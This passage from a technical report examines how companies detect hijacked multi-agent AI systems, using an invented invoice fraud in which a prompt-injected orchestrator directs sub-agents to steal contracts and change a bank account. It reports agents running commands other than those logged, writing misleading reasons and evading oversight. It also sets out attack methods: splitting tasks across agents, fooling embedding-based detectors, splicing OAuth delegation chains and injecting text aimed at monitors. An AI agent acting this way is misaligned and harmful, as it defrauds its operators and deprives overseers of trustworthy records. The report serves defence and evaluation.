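|---|---|---|
| Messages between R and P | Yes | Yes |
| The task's ID, status and results | Yes | Yes |
| The clerk's request and the supplier's email | Yes | Only if R includes them |
| P's instructions, memory and tools | Only what P or its card reveals | Yes |
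| Other agents that P asks for help | Only if P reveals them | Yes, but not their internal workings |

The accounting firm is therefore badly placed to detect the fraud unless R includes the email.

A2A labels each message with a role, but according to Google Cloud's technical reference *REST Resource*, the role only shows whether the message went from client to server or from server to client. A request that R copied from a stranger's email would have the same label as one that R copied from the clerk. R's software could add the text's origin to the message's optional metadata, but this would only help if P's software knew how to use it.

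### Ordinary requests with a harmful result

Even a monitor that can read every message might not recognise the fraud. R asks D for the supplier contracts, asks W to send some files to an outside address, and asks P to update a bank account. A clerk could have good reasons for all three requests, such as a contract renewal, a question for the company's solicitor and a supplier that has changed banks. Each agent also has permission to do its part.

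The company could forbid the sequence instead of the individual actions, for example by stopping any agent from sending files that another agent has just taken from the shared drive. This would prevent the theft but also stop the clerk from sending a contract to the solicitor. A more precise rule would block the upload only if the address came from an outsider's email. To apply that rule, the monitor would have to trace the address from the email through R to W.

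The request to P is harder still, because no message between the agents can establish whether the supplier really changed banks.

Attackers can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, as GTG-1002 did. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that standard monitors' recall, the share of attacks they catch, was 30% to 80% worse when attackers did this. Agents could also hide a message inside ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads every word may still miss it.

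### Whose name is in the log?

After an incident, the company needs to know which agent to stop. Jing and colleagues point to research on identifying the agent, message and step that caused a failure, because a failure is hard to contain without a diagnosis. But the log of the system the agents used may not identify any agent.

How P logs in affects what the accounting system can log about the changed bank account. In the table below, a service account is an account that belongs to software instead of a person.

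| What P uses to log in | Who the log says made the change |
|---|---|
| The clerk's own access token | The clerk |
| A service account that all the agents share | The shared account |
| An account of its own | P, but not the person it acted for |
| A token that names the clerk and P | P, acting for the clerk |

If an agent made the change with the clerk's token, the company might accuse the clerk of fraud. If it used the shared account, the company would know that software made the change, but not which agent did it or for whom. A log may contain other clues, such as the network address, but agents in the same process would usually share that address too.

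### The nested "act" claim

A standard already exists for tokens that name both a user and an agent. It is part of OAuth, a widely used system that gives software limited access to an account through tokens. The IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020 as *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). It lets a program trade one token for another that works with a different service.

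If the program presents only the user's token, the new token names only the user, and the agent effectively impersonates that person. If the program also presents a token that identifies the agent, the new token can include an "act" (actor) claim, which names the agent acting for the user.

Act claims can be nested to show earlier agents. Suppose the clerk asks R to process invoices, R asks P to change a bank account, and P calls the accounting system. The relevant part of P's token could look like this:

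```json
{
  "sub": "clerk@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-P",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-R"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (short for "subject") identifies the clerk. The outer act claim names P, which is using the token now, and the inner one names R, which acted before P. In a longer chain, the earliest agent would be the most deeply nested.

If an accounting system logged this token, investigators would have a good reason to look at R. But the system could not use R's presence to refuse the change, because the standard says that earlier actors are "informational only" and must not be considered in access decisions. A rule such as "reject bank changes if an agent that reads outside email is in the chain" would break the standard.

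The nested claim also depends on agents exchanging tokens. If P runs inside R's process and uses R's credentials, there may be no exchange and so no record of the handover.

### Proposals for verifiable records

The server that issues an OAuth token can sign it, and the signed token can name the user and both agents. The signature shows that the server issued this history, but it doesn't prove that each handover happened. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) goes too far in claiming that by the third handover, nothing cryptographic links the token to the user or agent that started the work. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software.

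*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an anonymous write-up from February 2026, describes how a compromised agent that takes part in several chains could combine tokens from different ones and get a properly signed token for a handover that never happened. An investigator who trusted that token might blame the wrong agent. The author used AI tools in the research and reports no test against a real product. But the underlying weakness is clear from the standard, which doesn't require a separate signature for each step.

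*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix. All tokens in a workflow would share an identifier. In the weaker version, the server that issues the tokens vouches for the chain. In the stronger version, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and each token carries a code that ties the new step to the earlier ones, so an agent could not insert another agent's step without that agent's signature.

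Companies could choose whether a recipient sees the whole chain of agents, part of it or only the current agent. Hiding earlier agents protects information about a company's internal systems, but the recipient then can't apply rules that depend on those agents.

The proposal would not stop the invoice fraud. R did ask P to change the bank account, so R's signature would be valid and the chain would be accurate. Prasad and colleagues say the proposal does not cover whether the request itself is safe. They also leave out a way to find sibling branches. The theft of the contracts runs through D and W, so an investigator would have to piece it together from separate tokens.

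In a related draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a common way for different kinds of OAuth token to describe agents. Under it, access decisions would still ordinarily be based on the most recent agent. Both proposals are unfinished drafts by individuals, and the IETF hasn't adopted either as a standard.

### Joining a parent's records to a child's

Developers can already connect records from different programs using distributed tracing. Each operation produces a record called a span, which has its own ID and a trace ID shared by all the spans in the same job. Suppose R's span has ID 1 and belongs to trace 500. When R calls P, R's software passes both numbers to P's software, which gives P's span a new ID, say 2, and records 500 as the trace and 1 as the parent. Anyone who searches for trace 500 can find both spans and see that P's work came from R.

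OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for such records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, asking an agent to do something and running a tool. A span can include the agent's name, ID and version, the model, a conversation ID, and whether the agent ran in the caller's process or elsewhere. According to OpenTelemetry, a later version adds a span for a whole workflow.

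OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still in development, so products may record the same event differently. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

The conventions also leave out some of what an investigator would need. Recording the text of messages is optional, so a trace may show that R called P but not what R asked for. The span for creating an agent is mainly for remote services, so a sub-agent created inside R's process may first appear when R gives it work. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it. The parent ID partly addresses this by leading back to R, but it doesn't show whether R had the clerk's permission.

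A trace can break in several places:

- An agent may not produce spans, or its software may not pass on the trace ID. Product documentation from Honeycomb, which sells a tool for viewing traces, similarly says that every span in a conversation needs the same conversation ID for the tool to group them.
- Shared memory may carry no trace ID. If P reads R's note a week later, P's work will probably belong to a new trace.
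- Another organisation may ignore the trace ID or keep its records private.

The A2A task ID can partly repair the last kind of break. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the server creates an ID for each new task. If R's company and the accounting firm both keep that ID, they can match their records after an incident. But if P passes the work to an agent at a third company, that company's server will create another ID, and only the accounting firm may be able to connect the two.

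### Can separate monitors reveal an attack across several agents?

Ben Naim argues that watching each agent separately can't reveal an attack that moves between them, however many monitors a company buys. He gives an invented example of a support system in which three agents carry out an attack, though each does only what it has permission to do. A customer's ticket contains a hidden instruction, and the first agent includes it in a summary. The second agent retrieves 2,400 customer records instead of one. The third emails a summary of those records to an approved partner address.

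But the example doesn't fully support his claim. Retrieving 2,400 records when the task needs one is unusual for the second agent, and Ben Naim accepts that a monitor might flag this, depending on its threshold. A separate monitor can catch an attack that makes one agent behave strangely, but it will have more trouble identifying the cause or the other agents involved.

An attacker can spread small actions across many agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that such an attack can look like normal background noise on each agent's dashboard. Suppose a company has 50 agents, and each sets off an average of one minor alarm a day. An attacker then makes one attempt on every agent, which adds one alarm to each. If alarms are random and independent, an agent has two or more on about 26% of normal days, so two alarms on one agent mean little. But the company's total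 rises from about 50 to about 100, and it would exceed 70 on fewer than one normal day in 200, so adding up the alarms across agents reveals the attack.

To catch the invoice attack, the company would have to connect the contents of different records. Adding up alarms wouldn't help, because R makes only one request to each agent and there may be no alarms to add up. A monitor with both R's email and W's upload could detect that the upload address first appeared in the supplier's message. Neither record shows this by itself unless R quoted the email to W. The match would be a reason to check, not proof, because a supplier might legitimately ask for a document to be sent to a new address.

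### Detectors that use the message graph

Researchers have built detectors that treat a whole group of agents as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each message is a link. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. A neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents that send it messages, and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. After each round of messages, the system cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents.

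Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on groups of agents that discussed and answered questions. Some agents spread false information because of planted instructions, poisoned memory or misleading tool results. The table shows the attack success rate in the third round for agents connected in a chain.

| Model and attack | Without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, planted instructions (common-sense questions) | 45.9% | 27.5% |
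| GPT-4o, planted instructions (maths questions) | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, misleading tool results | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, misleading tool results | 69.6% | 60.8% |

The benefit therefore varied greatly with the model and the attack. In the first row, the rate was already 29.1% before the agents exchanged any messages, so G-Safeguard prevented the spread but not the initial errors. All these models are now old.

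G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks, which few companies have for their own agents. A later detector, BlindGuard, learns without labels, according to *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026). But both detectors depend on embeddings, and *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that compressing a whole message into one embedding can lose small details. In the invoice example, the important detail might be a single account number.

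Another weakness is that most detectors judge an agent after it has produced its output. *SAIGuard* (2026) warns that the damage may be irreversible by then. If P has already changed the bank account, cutting P's links won't undo the change. SAIGuard instead simulates, before delivering a message, how it might affect the group, and intervenes if the result differs from normal patterns.

### Attackers who adapt

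Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that detectors such as G-Safeguard did well partly because the test attackers were obvious. The attackers often wrote highly persuasive messages, while honest agents wrote short statements about the task. A detector could learn to recognise this difference in style and still miss an attacker who wrote like the honest agents.

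They also show mathematically why a detector must accept some messages that resemble honest ones. Let s(h) be the detector's score for a message with embedding h, and suppose it accepts any message that scores zero or more. Suppose also that every honest message scores at least γ, and that moving a distance d between embeddings changes the score by at most Ld. A message at distance d from an honest one then scores at least

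γ − Ld.

The detector therefore accepts every message whose distance d from an honest one is at most γ/L. If γ is 2 and L is 4, it accepts any message within 0.5 of an honest one, regardless of its content. Training on obvious attacks can make γ large, which widens this range.

Zhang and colleagues built three attacks to test whether a harmful message can fit inside the zone, since the proof doesn't show this. In the first, the attacker's messages moved gradually towards the wrong answer. The second put a short instruction inside a long, ordinary message. The third made honest agents disagree, so that the attacker's messages stood out less. The researchers report that all three evaded detectors based on embeddings.

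The researchers also measured a model's confidence, using the probabilities it assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes. They either blocked low-confidence messages or labeled them so that other agents would rely on them less. This made the groups more resistant to the attacks, but both confidence and embeddings became less useful over several rounds, as honest agents began repeating the attacker's claims. The signals faded faster when more agents were connected to each other, so a detector has to act early.

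The confidence signal may not work as well on the invoice fraud. The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' study argued for wrong answers to questions with known answers, such as which gas makes up most of the atmosphere. R only has to ask for a bank account to be changed, and its model may be just as confident writing a fraudulent request as a genuine one. A company would also need the word probabilities from every agent it wanted to check, and A2A doesn't require an outside agent to share them.

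## What does runtime visibility reveal, and what does it cost?

Runtime visibility means recording what people and other agents ask an agent to do, what it decides, which tools it calls and what it delegates. The case for it is that other records show an action without its cause. In the invoice fraud, the accounting system records the changed bank account, and EDR records at most a connection. A runtime record could also show that the clerk asked R to process invoices, R read an email with new bank details, and R then asked P to change the account.

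*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the system Uber uses to monitor its employees' agents, gives another example. An employee asks an agent to summarise a ticket, and the agent reads the employee's login keys and contacts an outside server. Agents read files and contact servers all day, so the warning sign is the mismatch between these actions and the request.

The argument is slightly too strong if it means that only a record of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and delegations can link an action to its cause. Without any record from the agents, an investigator could still search the clerk's mailbox for the new account number and find the email. But the mailbox wouldn't show whether R followed the email or which agent acted on it.

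*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example record of a single tool call, with the session, the user, the step of the agent's plan, the tool and the token that authorised the call. An investigator could use such records to look up which calls used a particular token after the agent changed its plan.

### Four places to collect the records

How much a company learns about a sub-agent depends on where it collects its records.

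| Source of the records | What they can show about a sub-agent | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Session logs on the computer | Its assignment, reasoning and tool calls, if the product saves them | Anything the product doesn't save or an attacker deletes |
| Hooks in the agent program | Its creation, and its tool calls before they happen | What a command does after it starts |
| A gateway for model and tool traffic | The text it exchanges with its model and outside tools | Local files and commands, and traffic that takes another route |
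| The operating system's kernel | Processes, files and connections, and in some tools the model traffic | Which agent acted, if several share a process |

Uber's sensor reads the session logs saved by three coding agents, Cursor, Cline and Claude Code. These files usually remain after an agent stops, so the sensor can find a sub-agent that ran for only five seconds, which a scan of running processes would probably miss. But an attacker who can write to the same folder may be able to change the log. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave*, about their own monitoring tool, that adding a checksum doesn't solve this if the attacker can change the checksum too.

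A hook is a script or service that the agent program calls at set moments. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code calls a SubagentStart hook whenever an agent creates a sub-agent. This hook can report the creation but can't prevent it. A PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and can block it. Claude Code creates sub-agents through a tool call, so a PreToolUse hook should be able to stop a sub-agent from starting. An older version of the page lists the sub-agent tool among those that a PreToolUse hook can match.

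Claude Code also runs hooks inside sub-agents and passes them the IDs of the sub-agent and the user's prompt. A company can therefore tell P's tool calls from R's when both run in one process. But hooks follow Claude Code's own tools, so a hook that monitors the file-editing tools doesn't run when a shell command rewrites the same file.

A gateway sits between agents and the models and tools they use. Li and colleagues accept that a gateway is easier to build than their sensor, but they object that it requires changes to the agent programs, doesn't work with streamed responses (those that arrive in pieces), and misses context such as which packages are on the computer. The objection about streaming is probably too strong, because a gateway could copy a response as it passes and would need to delay it only if the response had to be checked before delivery.

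They suggest that agent programs could add the user's original request to each MCP tool call, so that a gateway could compare the two. This would help against a compromised agent only if the program filled in the request itself. If the model filled it in, R could claim that the clerk had asked for the change of bank account.

### Watching from the kernel

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every file and connection, so a tool that records there doesn't rely on the agent program to report its own activity. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records what an agent's processes do using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It also reads the agent's exchanges with its model where the encryption software handles them as plain text.

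AgentSight then links the two records. It looks for actions by the agent's process or its descendants, actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and names or commands that appear in both records. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, from which a second model identified a probable attack. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

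An attack can outlast that time window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that schedules a malicious program to run an hour later. The operating system starts the program, so the program is not a descendant of the agent, and no recent model reply explains it. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with a model and copies the label to files the agent writes. A process that later opens one of those files also receives the label.

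In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file that agents read at startup, and a later session followed it. The label connected the two sessions. An ordinary trace would probably lose this link, just as it would when P reads R's note a week later. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues tested only these two attacks and haven't measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

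A wrong connection can be worse than none, because a company may stop the wrong agent. Wong and Chen therefore use a cautious rule to link commands to processes. For a command s that an agent reports, let K(s) be the set of observed processes that fit it within a few seconds. Their rule is

φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise.

If two sub-agents run the same command at the same time, two processes fit and the tool makes no link. But if the tool misses the real process and detects one similar process, it links the command to the wrong one. This can easily happen with Wong and Chen's portable collector, which takes snapshots at intervals. If it takes one every 250 milliseconds, it will catch a 50-millisecond process only about one time in five.

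The portable collector also added 62% to 409% to the running time of three test workloads, so a ten-second job would take about 16 to 51 seconds. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) reports that tools that monitor a large set of system calls produce very large logs and lose a considerable part of them.

When several agents share a process, neither EDR nor kernel tools can directly show which agent acted, a problem Wong and Chen note. Tools that read the model traffic can only partly solve it by matching text and timing.

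### How Uber's ADR works

Uber has run ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) on employees' MacBooks for over ten months. It has reached more than 7,200 computers and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Uber has published the sensor, detector and benchmark so others can repeat the tests.

The sensor runs once an hour, for about 0.2 seconds each time. It reconstructs each session from the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning, its MCP tool calls and their results. It also records which MCP servers and software packages were available. Li and colleagues describe how it links these records within a session, but not how it links a sub-agent to its parent.

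A two-stage detector then examines the sessions. In the first stage, a model quickly checks for signs such as requests for credentials, changes of privilege or risky combinations of ordinary steps. It drops clearly harmless sessions and passes the rest to a second model for investigation. The second model can read a tool's source code, check company policies and search a library of known attacks.

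Before deployment, a separate program called the Explorer looks for attacks that the detector might miss. It generates variants of known attacks, runs them in isolation and scores each one as

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2,

where ε measures how far the attack gets, σ how natural it looks and τ how much damage it could do. The exponent gives extra weight to damage. The Explorer keeps the variants with the highest scores, changes them and tests them again. Useful discoveries go into the library that the second stage consults.

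### Results on two benchmarks

Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench, a benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. The tasks use 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls each. The researchers took some tasks from earlier benchmarks, used GPT-4 to write more harmless ones, and based the attacks on 17 techniques from public incidents, research and Uber's experience.

They compared ADR with three other detectors, and also tested all four on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection.

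| Detector | ADR-Bench attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo false alarms, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR did best on both, but it still missed a third of the attacks on ADR-Bench. Its results there also varied by type of attack.

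| Type of attack | Caught by ADR |
|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse | 1 of 5 |
| Bypassing security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Manipulating reasoning or data | 5 of 9 |
| Disrupting operations | 4 of 4 |

Permission abuse has the worst result and is probably the most relevant to the invoice fraud, in which P misuses access it really has. But five attacks are too few to establish a rate. With one success in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 72%.

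The first stage, a quick check meant to drop only clearly harmless tasks, also dropped some real attacks. When the researchers removed it and sent every task to the second stage, ADR caught about 80% of the attacks instead of 67%, with two false alarms. The quick check reduced the cost per task from $0.031 to $0.024 and the time from 28.1 to 18.5 seconds. If real sessions cost the same as benchmark tasks, checking 10,000 sessions a day with both stages would cost $240 a day.

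Without access to the tools' source code, ADR caught only 57% of the attacks. Removing the company policies made almost no difference, which suggests that most of these attacks broke obvious rules. Detecting a fraudulent change of bank details might depend much more on policy, such as a rule that someone must phone the supplier first.

The same team built ADR and ADR-Bench, and ADR's attack library uses the same classification of techniques as the benchmark, so ADR-Bench may overstate how well ADR performs. AgentDojo is a useful check because outsiders built it, but it covers only prompt injection. The tests used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models could do better or worse.

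### Why half of the production alerts were false

Uber's analysts reviewed the sessions that ADR flagged in daily use. They judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had set them off.

These figures are compatible with the benchmark, partly because they have different denominators. The benchmark gives the share of harmless tasks that triggered an alert, while the production figure gives the share of alerts that were false. If ADR sent analysts 20 alerts a day, about ten would be false, which is half of the alerts but only 0.1% of 10,000 sessions. Li and colleagues don't give the number of alerts, so we can't calculate the real false alarm rate.

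Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as those in which an agent analysed a large codebase. The researchers describe many of these alerts as cautious referrals that a person later cleared, not as clear mistakes. They also say ADR-Bench covers a wide range of attacks and isn't meant to reflect how often each one happens at Uber.

In practice, leaked credentials were the most common real problem, and other attacks were extremely rare. ADR found hundreds of credentials that people had accidentally shared outside the company. These findings are valuable, but they are weak evidence of whether ADR can catch a compromised agent. The evidence for that comes from the benchmarks, an internal hacking exercise and a reconstruction of a known attack through a Jira ticket. Uber also can't know what share of real attacks ADR caught, because nobody has a list of the ones it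 missed.

### Zero false alarms in 260 tasks

The benchmark result looks perfect, but 260 tasks are too few to rule out a false alarm rate that would matter at Uber's scale. If the true rate is p and tasks are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 260 tasks is (1 − p)²⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

(1 − p)²⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.15%.

At 95% confidence, the actual false-alert rate could be as high as about 1.15%. With 10,000 harmless sessions a day, that rate would produce about 115 false alerts. If each took 15 minutes to review, they would take almost 29 hours of analyst time a day.

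Whether this is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily sessions are attacks and ADR catches two thirds of them, as it did on the benchmark.

| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Attacks caught a day | Share of alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15% | 115 | 6.7 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6.7 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 6.7 | 87% |

The benchmark is too small to distinguish these rates. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, ADR would have a 77% chance of raising no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm. On AgentDojo, ADR raised false alarms on three of 55 harmless tasks (5.5%), which is far above all three rates, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

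The calculation also assumes that benchmark tasks resemble real sessions, but Uber's experience with large codebases suggests that some real sessions are harder to judge. Analysts who see mostly false alerts may also start to clear them too quickly, which makes correct alerts less useful.

### Detection after the damage

The sensor runs hourly, so a session waits half an hour on average before ADR collects it. In the invoice example, R could read the email, create its sub-agents and have P change the bank account within a minute or two. The alert might still arrive in time for the clerk to change the account back before the company next pays that supplier, but nobody could recover the contracts that W had sent to the attacker.

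Uber had the same problem with credentials. By the time ADR reported one, it had often left the company, and there were too many alerts to review by hand. Uber therefore added a hook that checks each prompt for secrets before the agent receives it and can block the prompt. The hook looks for known patterns and for the randomness typical of passwords and keys. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. This figure doesn't measure how many credentials the hook missed.

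Blocking hooks are a good way to deal with the delay when a simple rule can detect the danger. They are less useful against the invoice fraud, because a fraudulent account number looks like a legitimate one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple checks fail when an attack depends on what a tool does or why the agent is using it.

A hook can instead call a model for a judgement, but every check adds time. ADR needed 2.3 seconds for tasks that needed only its first stage. If a check before each tool call took that long, a typical ADR-Bench task, with 28.5 calls, would take about 66 seconds longer. A company could limit the delay by checking only a few actions, such as changes to bank details.

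The company also has to decide what happens when a hook fails. By default, if a hook crashes, takes too long or has the wrong file path, Claude Code usually lets the action go ahead. For hooks that run commands or call web services, Anthropic added a setting that blocks the action instead. With that setting, a broken hook stops ordinary work as well as attacks, so companies may be reluctant to use it widely. Administrators can also install hooks that users can't turn off.

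### When the record is wrong

A log of an agent's reasoning contains text that the model wrote, which may not describe what caused the action. R could follow the hidden instruction but write that the supplier has changed banks, and an analyst who relied on that plausible reason might approve the change. Wong and Chen note that their own records can preserve everything a product supplies but don't include the model's hidden state.

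An agent's tool calls are easier to check than its reasoning because they should have effects outside the model. If a log shows that an agent ran a command, the kernel should have a record of a matching process. This check would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, when METR found transcripts in which agents appeared to run one command but had run another. No similar outside record exists for an agent's reasoning, so a company should give the reasoning less weight than the actions.

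Records can also be accurate but incomplete. *AUDITA* (2026) argues that standard agent records have no field that ties an entry to a signed identity, and that nothing proves a trace is complete. A delegation missing from the trace may therefore look like one that never happened.

Some failures also produce no unusual entry. In the demonstration where a sub-agent changed a file that the main agent had just verified, each agent behaved normally from its own point of view. Cai and colleagues warn that a runtime detector may not flag such a mismatch as a distinct event. It would have to compare the time of the check with the time of the change.

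### Misleading the monitor

A model that reads agents' records also reads any attack text in them. An invoice could include instructions to both R and the monitor. Li and colleagues list this as a risk. They fix the versions of their models and prompts, and rerun both benchmarks before changing a model or prompt. This protects against accidental changes, but it can't show how ADR would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

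Claude Code's auto mode reduces this risk by limiting what the monitor receives. In this mode, a classifier model reviews tool calls. Anthropic says the classifier never receives tool results, so text on a web page can't reach it that way. It does receive the user's messages. If a similar classifier reviewed P's work, it could detect that the clerk had asked for invoice processing and not for a change of bank account, even though it had never received the email.

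But the same limit also removes evidence, because a classifier that can't read the email can't tell that the new account number came from it. A hook can pass the classifier a short note about a tool's result, such as where the data came from. Anthropic warns developers not to copy untrusted text into this note, because the design is meant to keep that text from reaching the classifier. Ordinary software could instead write a note such as "this result came from an outside email", which would give the classifier useful information without including the attacker's words.

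### Private data and too much of it

A complete record of an agent's work can contain source code, passwords, customer data and whatever an employee typed. An attacker who gained access to these records might learn more than they could from any single agent. Uber keeps its records for 13 months and gives access only to security staff. It removes the secrets that its automatic scan detects, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before launch.

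These measures reduce the risk, but they don't remove the conflict between privacy and detection. If a company deletes the text of prompts, it loses the evidence that an action didn't match the request. A company could record only basic facts for most actions, such as which agent called which tool, and keep the full text for sensitive ones. It should also consider where the monitor runs, because using an outside provider's model means sending that provider the records.

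Groups of agents also produce more data than single agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that the volume can overwhelm a company's systems, and that the cost of analysis may force the company to record only a sample. Sampling is especially damaging to records of delegation chains. If a company independently records each agent's work with 10% probability, it has a 34% chance of recording at least one agent in a chain of four (1 − 0.9⁴), but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of recording all four. It would do better to choose 10% of chains at random and record every agent in them.

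### Has anyone measured detection of new sub-agents?

None of these evaluations measures how well a tool detects the creation of a sub-agent. The closest of ADR-Bench's 17 techniques is collusion between malicious agents. ADR caught all five attacks in the category that includes collusion, but agents can collude without one having created another. Li and colleagues leave protocols for coordinating several agents to future work.

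Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight to monitor a team of six Claude Code sub-agents and recorded 3,153 events after combining related ones. They used the records to study coordination and found, for example, that agents sometimes delayed each other by locking the same files. They didn't count how many sub-agents AgentSight found or missed. Bao and colleagues tested a delayed program and a poisoned instruction file, neither of which required a new sub-agent.

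In Claude Code, a SubagentStart hook directly reports the creation of a sub-agent, so recording it may be the easier part. Other products may offer no such event, and a hook can fail. But even a perfect list of new sub-agents would include ordinary ones too, and no published test here shows how often a monitor can pick out the few that serve an attacker.

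## What does agent security posture management add?

With agent security posture management, a company works out what an attacker could do with each agent and tries to limit it before an attack, rather than trying to detect a hijacked agent. It keeps an inventory of its agents, checks their configuration, permissions and connections, and corrects the risks it finds.

### From inventory to correction

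Agent security posture management begins with finding the agents. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence, which differ in reliability: code that constructs an agent, a deployment that runs one, and a credential issued to one. Code is not conclusive, for example, because developers may never deploy it. Even a running process can be misleading. On Canale and Soulis' laptop, a Claude Desktop background service was running although the app itself had last run eighteen days earlier.

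Each agent then needs an owner who knows what it is for. Entra, Microsoft's identity system, can record a "sponsor", the person or group Microsoft expects a company to contact after an incident. These records go out of date when people leave. Microsoft (2026) lists agents without an active owner among ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little code.

The next step is to list each agent's tools, credentials and permitted delegations. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard record for this, modelled on the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The record also covers memory, required approvals and whether the logs would let investigators reconstruct an incident. This information can be hard to collect. For example, Canale and Soulis' program read MCP settings only from the user's profile, so it would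 miss a server that a developer had declared in a project folder.

Once the list is complete, the company can look for risky combinations. Microsoft gives the example of a help desk agent that someone connects to an internal database and opens to users without a login, because only colleagues are supposed to use it. This simple agent has more than half of the ten misconfigurations. Another agent might run with its maker's permissions, which gives every user the maker's access. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a tool that finds some of these faults in code and MCP settings before deployment.

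Corrections include removing a permission, requiring a login or a person's approval, and quarantining an agent that nobody uses. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) argues that a company should record excess authority as a vulnerability and keep the record open until someone narrows the authority, adds a missing control, accepts the risk or verifies that the problem is gone. Unlike a software bug, excess authority can't be fixed with an update. Microsoft also advises removing inherited permissions that agents don't use, but a company needs records of the agents' activity to identify those permissions.

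All ten of Microsoft's misconfigurations concern one agent at a time. In the invoice example, R, D, W and P could pass every check and still let an attacker change the bank account.

### Connected agents in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender handles connected agents separately, through an inventory that is still in preview. The inventory covers cloud agents from Microsoft and some other companies, as well as agents found on employees' computers. Microsoft says the inventory recognises more than 20 local agents and shows whether they approve their own actions automatically.

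Security teams can search the inventory through a table called AgentsInfo. According to Microsoft's description, the table has columns for an agent's owners, declared tools, permissions and MCP servers. Another column, ConnectedAgents, lists the other agents each agent works with, so a team could search for every agent connected to P.

Microsoft calls orchestrators "coordinator agents" and treats them as a greater risk, because a compromise "cascades into every sub agent under its control". Defender can show how an attacker might reach a coordinator, for example through an interface exposed to the internet. It also recommends human approval for agents that combine high autonomy with a high risk of indirect prompt injection. That recommendation would probably apply to R, which reads strangers' emails and directs three other agents. Microsoft doesn't say whether Defender adds up the permissions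 of all the agents a coordinator directs.

### How far R can reach

That sum is an agent's reach: its own permissions plus those of every agent it can direct, either itself or through other agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, defines a similar quantity. If A(U) is the set of actions that agent U can take, and U can influence agents V₁ to Vₖ, then

reach(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ … ∪ A(Vₖ).

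R has two permissions of its own, to read mail and to create agents. D, W and P have one each, so R's reach is five permissions. The table shows what happens when the company removes a link.

| Delegation links | R's reach | What a hijacked R could do |
|---|---|---|
| R directs D, W and P | Mail, creating agents, shared drive, web, accounting | Steal the contracts and change the bank account |
| R no longer directs P | Mail, creating agents, shared drive, web | Steal the contracts |
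| R no longer directs W | Mail, creating agents, shared drive, accounting | Change the bank account |
| R no longer directs P, but D does | All five | Steal the contracts and change the bank account |

The last row shows why removing a link may achieve nothing if another route exists. The calculation also assumes that R can't create another agent with P's permissions.

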